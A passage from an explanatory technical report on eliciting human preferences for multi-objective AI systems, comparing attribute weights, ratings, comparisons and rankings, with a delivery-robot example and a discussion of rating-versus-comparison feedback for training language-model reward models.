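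*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers a different account, in which people give the prominent attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Selecting a policy means telling options apart, so one could argue that choices resemble the real decision more closely. But an owner makes that decision once and then lives with the robot for years, and it isn't obvious that the goal at purchase should outweigh everything afterwards.

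There may also be no single true weight for either format to recover. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) draws on research suggesting that people often construct preferences while answering instead of recalling existing ones. On that view, the designer's task is to provide a procedure that helps people reach well-considered answers.

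The available standards don't resolve the dispute. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that von Nitzsch and Weber validated other weights against matching weights, although Borcherding and colleagues had found matching the least consistent method. Asking users which result they like better doesn't help much either. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants rated the scores that each method gave their jobs, without knowing which method had produced them. Every method's average rating was between 2.4 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

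A more convincing test would let people use both robots for a month and see which one they keep. Until then, a system that gets conflicting answers could show the owner the conflict, for example that they chose D over C even though their earlier answer implied that C's speed made up for its lower safety. Whichever answer the owner revises, the system learns more than it would by averaging the two.

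### Changing the question and training the user

Matching can bias the weights because people stop adjusting too soon, as in the ski-trip study. If they always adjust the most important attribute, its weight comes out too high. If they instead adjust the other attributes to match a full improvement in the least important one, the least important attribute's weight comes out too low. Sun and colleagues tested both versions with 336 participants choosing an apartment on three attributes. This anchoring significantly affected the weights, and combining the two versions reduced the bias.

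This remedy doesn't help with the delivery robot because, with only two objectives, both versions ask the user to adjust speed to match a full improvement in safety. The system can still reverse the question by asking how much extra safety would make up for losing 0.5 of speed. For the user with w = 0.55, the correct answer is 0.61. If the user stops 20% short on each question, the system infers w = 0.494 from this one and 0.605 from the one in the first table, which average to about 0.55.

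Importance scores and swing weights are also prone to anchoring. Sun and colleagues describe a study by Rezaei (2021) in which people estimated weights with known true values. Importance scores start from the least important attribute and swing weights from the most important, yet people using either method overweighted the less important attributes and underweighted the more important ones. Swing wording may therefore reduce range neglect without making the weights accurate overall.

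Evidence for training is weaker. Reviewing research on anchoring, Sun and colleagues conclude that warning people about the bias or encouraging them to think harder often has limited effects, while restructuring the task works more consistently. With practice, people relied less on the anchor in a forecasting task, but forecasts, unlike preferences, have correct answers to learn from. Borcherding and colleagues recommend careful interactive questioning to make matching more consistent, together with pricing out.

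Professional analysts may avoid some of these errors. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised to find no reports of such biases from real applications. They believe that the risks exist there too and that people have ignored them. An untrained user who answers a robot's questions without an analyst is even less protected from these errors.

### Why ask for weights anyway

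A set of weights covers every objective in one answer. One comparison between two traffic settings gives at most one bit about 11 objectives, while a list of 11 scores gives at least a rough position for each. Someone who wants the robot to be safer can also see and change the weight the system is using, which is much easier than finding out which of 20 earlier comparisons led to the current policy. Because the weights don't refer to particular policies, they remain usable when the system learns new policies, as long as the scales keep their meaning.

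They still can't select a policy like E, which no linear utility function favours. Revising weights can also be confusing when there are few policies. If the robot's user lowers the weight on speed from 60 to 51, nothing happens, because B remains the best policy. Lowering it from 51 to 49 replaces B with C. Showing the selected policy next to the weights would let the user see whether a revision changes the policy, and judge the robot's behaviour rather than the importance of speed in the abstract.

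### A teacher who follows supplied weights

A system can also combine weights and comparisons by telling a person what to value and asking which behaviour fits. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) do this in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns the reward for each objective when no engineer has written it down. Each piece of training data contains two clips, a set of weights, and a label saying which clip is better under those weights or that neither is. The system fits a separate reward for each objective, using a Bradley-Terry model in which

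utility of a clip = sum of (supplied weight × learned reward for that objective)

It then trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input. An operator of an energy store could raise the weight on cost when electricity is expensive, and the policy would change its behaviour without retraining.

The teacher in the experiments was a program that knew the true rewards, multiplied them by the weights and never made a mistake. With its labels, the method roughly matched or beat one that used the true rewards directly on most measures across five simulated tasks. These results show that the algorithm can learn from such labels, but the experiments did not test whether a person could supply them.

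Mu and colleagues assume that the teacher can judge any two clips under any weights, always gives the same answer to the same question, and never contradicts themselves across pairs. For clips of policies B and C, the correct label changes when the weight on speed crosses 0.5. A teacher given a speed weight of 0.48 has to see that B is faster by exactly as much as C is safer, then notice that safety counts slightly more. This requires both judging safety from a clip and understanding a numerical weight, and both are difficult.

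A person would also need almost six hours to do one round of the program's labelling, at the 8.7 comparisons a minute that people managed in White and colleagues' trial. Each round had 3,000 labels, because the program labelled 300 pairs of clips under 10 sets of weights. The person could save time by watching each pair once and answering for all 10 sets of weights, but would then have to make 10 similar judgements in a row.

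The labels reflect how the teacher interprets the supplied weights, so the teacher's misunderstandings become part of the learned rewards. If teachers treat "60% safety" as a vague instruction to be careful, the system will learn a scale on which 60% means that. This could help if the same person later sets the weights, because a consistent misreading in the labels would cancel the same misreading in the request. Anyone else who sets the weights will get a policy based on the teacher's interpretation of 60%.

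Mu and colleagues prove that a simpler kind of question is enough to find the Pareto front. The teacher puts all the weight on one objective at a time, answering "which is faster?" and then "which is safer?" People could answer these questions far more reliably, and the answers also identify undominated policies that no mixture of weights would select. But if the answers are error-free, they give only an order on each objective. They could show that B is faster than C and C is safer than B, but not how much speed a given amount of safety is worth. The teacher would still have to answer some questions that trade one objective against the other before anyone could enter "60% safety" and get a predictable robot.

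## Whether people repeat and agree with their own answers

If a user's stated weights change with the wording of the question, the user may want different things under each wording, or may just answer inconsistently. Asking the same question twice helps tell these apart.

### Asking twice and asking in two formats

Test-retest reliability measures how often a user gives the same answer when the system repeats a question after a break. Suppose the delivery robot's user answers all six pairwise questions on Monday and again two weeks later, and changes only the answer about B and C. The repeat rate is 5/6, or 83%. Random answers would match half the time, so researchers often correct for chance:

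(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (5/6 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 0.67

A user's repeat rate can be below 100% even if their preferences haven't changed. Under the probit model with σ = 0.1, the user with w = 0.55 chooses B over C 58% of the time, so they give the same answer twice only 51% of the time, compared with 88% for B and D. A study that asks about close pairs will therefore make people look less reliable than one that asks about easy pairs. Unreliable answers about close pairs also do little harm, since this user loses only 0.03 of utility by getting C instead of B.

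Cross-format agreement measures how often two formats put the same pair of policies in the same order. Suppose the same user also grades the four policies without error on the earlier three-point scale, rating B and C "good", A "fair" and D "poor". The grades match the comparisons on five of the six pairs and tie B with C, so agreement is again 83%.

Noise in either format lowers the agreement between them, so the two measures need to be read together. If the user gives their usual answer with probability p, then

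repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose people give the same answer to a repeated comparison 82% of the time, and their repeated ratings imply the same order 68% of the time. Then p, the probability that an answer matches the person's preference, is 0.9 for comparisons and 0.8 for ratings. If both formats reflect the same preferences, they should agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Agreement of only 60% would suggest that the formats bring out different preferences. This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard and all errors are independent.

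### Ties, coarse scales and memory

A coarser scale raises the repeat rate even when the user is no more careful. With the three grades above and σ = 0.1, the user gives B the same grade twice 60% of the time. With only two grades, "poor" and "not poor", and the same σ, this rises to 91%.

The same change lowers agreement between ratings and comparisons. Even a user who makes no errors now gives A, B and C the same grade, which ties three of the six pairs, so the ratings match the comparisons for only half of the pairs. If the researcher drops the ties, the same user's agreement is 100%.

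Memory also affects repeat rates. Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026), in *Rating or comparing?*, warn that over many trials, raters may recall earlier responses to stay consistent, cluster their answers on a few integers, and adjust their standard to the items they have seen. The first two habits make ratings look more reliable, while the third makes them look less reliable even if the user still ranks the items in the same order. In R4, Kharyal and colleagues allow for changing standards by letting the set of grades change during training. The simulated rater uses several grades for poor behaviour while the agent still performs badly, then merges them as better clips appear.

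A user can also repeat a mistake. In the earlier example, a user with w = 0.75 chose B instead of A because they gave the low end of each scale too much weight. If they do this every time, their repeat rate is 100%, but the system always picks the wrong policy. Agreement between formats doesn't rule out a consistent mistake either, because the students in the ski-trip study overweighted the low end in both choices and ratings.

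### Film ratings after fifteen days

Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011), in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, reported that comparisons were almost 20% more stable than ratings across a fifteen-day break. A companion paper, *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011), summarises their user studies, in which more than 200 participants rated or compared films and television series. Participants found comparisons easier but felt that ratings gave them more control.

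How much less noisy comparisons are, if they are "20% more stable" than ratings, depends on how stability is measured. Suppose comparisons repeat 80% of the time and ratings 67%. If the 67% refers to the order implied by two films' ratings, then ratings are about twice as noisy as comparisons, assuming normally distributed utilities and random pairs of films. That ratio is well above the threshold of about 1.25 at which comparisons become more informative. But if the 67% refers to repeating the exact grade on a five-point scale, ratings are less noisy than comparisons, because with equal noise and five equally common grades, exact grades would repeat only about 47% of the time.

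Correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem. In the equal-noise case, the corrected scores are still 0.60 for comparisons and 0.34 for ratings, because exact-match scoring counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. A fairer test would convert the answers in both formats into orderings of the same pairs, or calculate the correlation between a user's two sets of ratings.

When participants said they preferred one film to another, their ratings agreed 92.5% of the time, but when they said two films were equal, their ratings were equal only 42.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that a five-point scale has too many grades for some people, who give neighbouring scores to films they like equally, and too few for others, who have to give the same score to films they would put in order. In three-minute sessions, participants' comparisons produced between three and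 nine levels, with a median of five.

Some comparisons formed cycles, in which a participant preferred one film to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In one experiment, fewer than half of the participants produced any inconsistent cycle, and most of those had only one or two. Most of the cycles included at least one "equal" answer. Cycles of this kind can arise without any mistakes. Suppose the robot's user says "equal" whenever two utilities differ by less than 0.1. They call B equal to C, and C equal to A, but prefer B to A because those utilities differ by 0.115. These answers are contradictory if the system treats "equal" as an exact tie, but not if it treats "equal" as "close".

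Jones and colleagues suggest giving some comparisons less weight, or deleting the oldest comparison that conflicts with a new answer. Deleting it makes sense if the user has changed their mind, but if both answers were noisy, the older one is just as informative, and a response model that allows for noise can keep both.

All these numbers come from one research group and one kind of item. People often have opinions about films before a study begins, and they may be recalling those opinions. A delivery robot's owner, weighing speed against safety for the first time, may be less consistent in either format. Comparisons also don't always produce more agreement. Shah and colleagues found an exception with advertising taglines, although they measured agreement between people rather than each person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

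### Do people take less care lower down a ranking?

Economists who study consumer choice have tested rankings without asking anyone twice. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered logit, each pick in a ranking should lead to the same estimates of what people want. Researchers can therefore fit the model to the first choices alone, add the second choices and then the third, and check whether the estimates change.

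According to Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Chapman and Staelin (1982) started a line of studies which found that estimates from rankings change with the number of positions used. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrink steadily towards zero as lower positions are added, as if people became less certain about the options they like less. They proposed a model that gives each position its own noise level. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) went further and allowed the way people decide to differ between positions.

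The delivery robot example shows how to distinguish extra noise in answers from a difference in preferences. With β = 12 and w = 0.55, the model multiplies speed by 6.6 and safety by 5.4.

| Position in the ranking | Coefficient of speed | Coefficient of safety | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pick | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.55 |
| Second pick, if the user is noisier | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| Second pick, if the user wants something else | 3.3 | 5.4 | 0.38 |

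If only the noise grows, both coefficients shrink by the same factor and their ratio, which is the trade-off, stays the same. If the ratio changes, the second picks seem to follow different preferences from the first. The coefficients did not all shrink together in some studies, including Ben-Akiva and colleagues', where some constants for particular options grew or shrank while the other coefficients shrank. A system could give the lower positions less weight if they are only noisier, but if they follow different preferences, using them at all would bias its estimate of w.

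Yan and Yoo show that a third explanation can account for both patterns. Suppose three options have utilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and each person adds an independent error, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, to each utility. Everyone then ranks the options by these totals, taking as much care at the bottom as at the top. Out of 96 people, an average of 64 would rank the first option highest, 25 the second and 7 the third.

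The Plackett-Luce model requires the second option's odds against the third to be the same at every position. For first place, the odds are 25 to 7, so the second option wins 78% of the time. Among the 64 people who ranked the first option on top, the odds are 44 to 20, so the second option wins only 69% of the time. It takes more luck for the third option to beat both of the others than to beat just one. Using a model that assumes the wrong shape of error makes this difference look like noisier judgement at the second position.

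In this example, moving from first choices to full rankings lowers the first option's fitted advantage over the third by 17% and the second option's by 31%. Because the two falls are unequal, a researcher might also conclude that preferences had changed. If the second option is the baseline instead of the third, the estimated gap between the first and second options grows slightly, while the gap between the second and third shrinks. With normally distributed errors, the 17% and 31% falls become 15% and 27%.

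The effect on predictions is smaller. In the example with equally likely errors, the model fitted to full rankings predicts that the first option is the favourite of 64.9% of people, when the true share is 66.7%. For the third option, it predicts 10.3% instead of 7.3%.

Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, also attribute the apparent growth in noise further down a ranking to the logit model rather than to mental burden. They propose a rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal errors and calculates how earlier picks affect the chances of later ones. They then let the noise vary by position in the list. If noise still seems to grow further down, that is better evidence that people become less careful, provided the errors are close to normal.

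So neither the older studies nor Yan and Yoo establish whether people rank well or badly at the bottom. Repeating the same ranking task would be a more direct test. If the user takes equal care throughout, they should repeat their ordering of pairs at the bottom about as often as their ordering of equally close pairs at the top.

The answer affects how many policies a system should ask users to rank. The table extends the earlier calculation for equally good policies, which expressed the value of a ranking as a number of separate comparisons. The falls in β are illustrative, not estimated from data.

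| Reliability β at each later position | Ranking of four | Ranking of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.8 comparisons | 12.3 comparisons |
| 20% lower than at the one before | 2.8 comparisons | 4.6 comparisons |
| Half that of the one before | 1.9 comparisons | 2.4 comparisons |

If β falls by 20% per position, the top three places provide 78% of the information in a ranking of nine, compared with 42% if β doesn't fall. The system also has to account for the fall, or it will give too much weight to the bottom of the list. Until researchers measure how quickly a user's reliability falls, it seems sensible to ask for rankings of about four policies, or for only the top three of a longer list. The lower positions matter least anyway when the user wants only one policy.

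### Rating and comparing the same language-model answers

Developers of language models also use both ratings and comparisons to collect feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two agree. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answer a range of instructions five times each. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of answers to the same instruction, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings and checked them against the comparisons.

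Four people annotated each of 1,000 answers and 500 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did the same tasks on a larger scale, with 42,000 pairs available for the check.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Same result expected by chance | 33% | 38% |

Answers therefore differed between formats 59.4% of the time for people and 58% for the model. The last row shows the rates expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but each result were just as common. For both people and the model, answers matched only slightly more often than this baseline.

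Most of the disagreement involved a tie in one format, and reversals were much rarer. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons, partly because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or 6, whereas people often gave a perfect 7. Among the pairs with a clear preference in both formats, people's answers conflicted 34% of the time and the model's 38%. Jones and colleagues' film ratings contradicted or failed to reflect a stated preference only 7.5% of the time.

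Some of the human disagreement is unrelated to format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". By the same scoring, agreement between people's ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%, so changing the format was associated with about as much disagreement as changing the person. This benchmark is rough because the two figures combine annotators' answers differently, but it makes the 59.4% less alarming.

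Ties also mean different things for people and for the model. People could choose "equal" if they saw no difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and Bansal and colleagues recorded "equal" if its preference changed. Its "equal" rate of 47.1% is therefore closer to a measure of how often its preference changed than of how often it judged two answers equally good.

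The pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in quality, and people disagreed with each other more about them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on particular qualities when two answers are close. In one example, people who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them penalised the dense answer for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract mentions the opposite case, in which people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. There is no clear sign that either format consistently favours one quality.

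### What the choice of feedback did to the trained model

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They did not train on the human answers. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the best answer to each instruction. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

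When people judged by comparing, Alpaca-7B's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Using the model trained on ratings to select answers raised this to 39.2%, and using the model trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. Which model looked better depended on the evaluation format, and this was also true when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

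The evidence for a real reversal among human judges is weak. If each instruction counts as one independent judgement, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points. The 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be chance, and even the 5.9-point lead under comparisons is borderline. The experiment does show that comparison training appeared to have a clear advantage when evaluated by comparisons and none when evaluated by ratings. Anyone who collects comparisons, trains on them and evaluates by comparison would see only the favourable result.

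The 24,600 ratings cost $150 and the 46,500 comparisons cost $600, partly because the model judged each pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties because the reward model can't learn from them, which would leave about 24,600 comparisons at the tie rate above. The two reward models had similar numbers of usable labels, but the comparisons cost four times as much. The preference for the matching format also appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons before training, so using a different training method for each format can't fully explain it.

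Simulations often can't reproduce this kind of conflict. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* derives both simulated ratings and simulated comparisons from one underlying reward, so the two formats can disagree because of noise or rounding, but not because the simulated user cares more about accuracy when comparing than when rating.

### From pooled annotators to one robot owner

The annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and add their own judgement, without being given a score for each. They could disagree about how accurate an answer was as well as how much accuracy mattered. Both formats show the robot's user that B has a speed of 0.8 and a safety of 0.5, which removes the first source of disagreement. The weights can still change with the format, as they do in the prominence effect, and different methods for stating weights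 gave different results even when people described their own jobs. If the user judges clips instead of value vectors, the robot's case becomes more like the language-model case.

Pooling people's answers can create disagreement even if each person is perfectly consistent. The couple who share the robot have w = 0.9 and w = 0.1. If one does all the ratings and the other all the comparisons, the formats disagree on all six pairs, and someone who sees only the pooled data might blame the formats. Mixed tastes can also make the estimates from pooled rankings change with position, because the Plackett-Luce model assumes a single utility function. Nair and colleagues note that Yan and Yoo's proposed remedies include models that allow for such differences.

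A system with one user can avoid this problem by asking that user a few questions twice, with the positions of the two policies swapped the second time. The swap catches users who always pick the option on the left, who would seem perfectly reliable if the questions were repeated exactly. A few repeats can't measure one person's reliability precisely, since someone who repeats 80% of their answers still has a 41% chance of repeating four out of four. The system can also add the repeated answers to its utility model like any others. Repeats are most useful on pairs that could change which policy the user gets, such as B and C rather than B and D for the user with w = 0.55.
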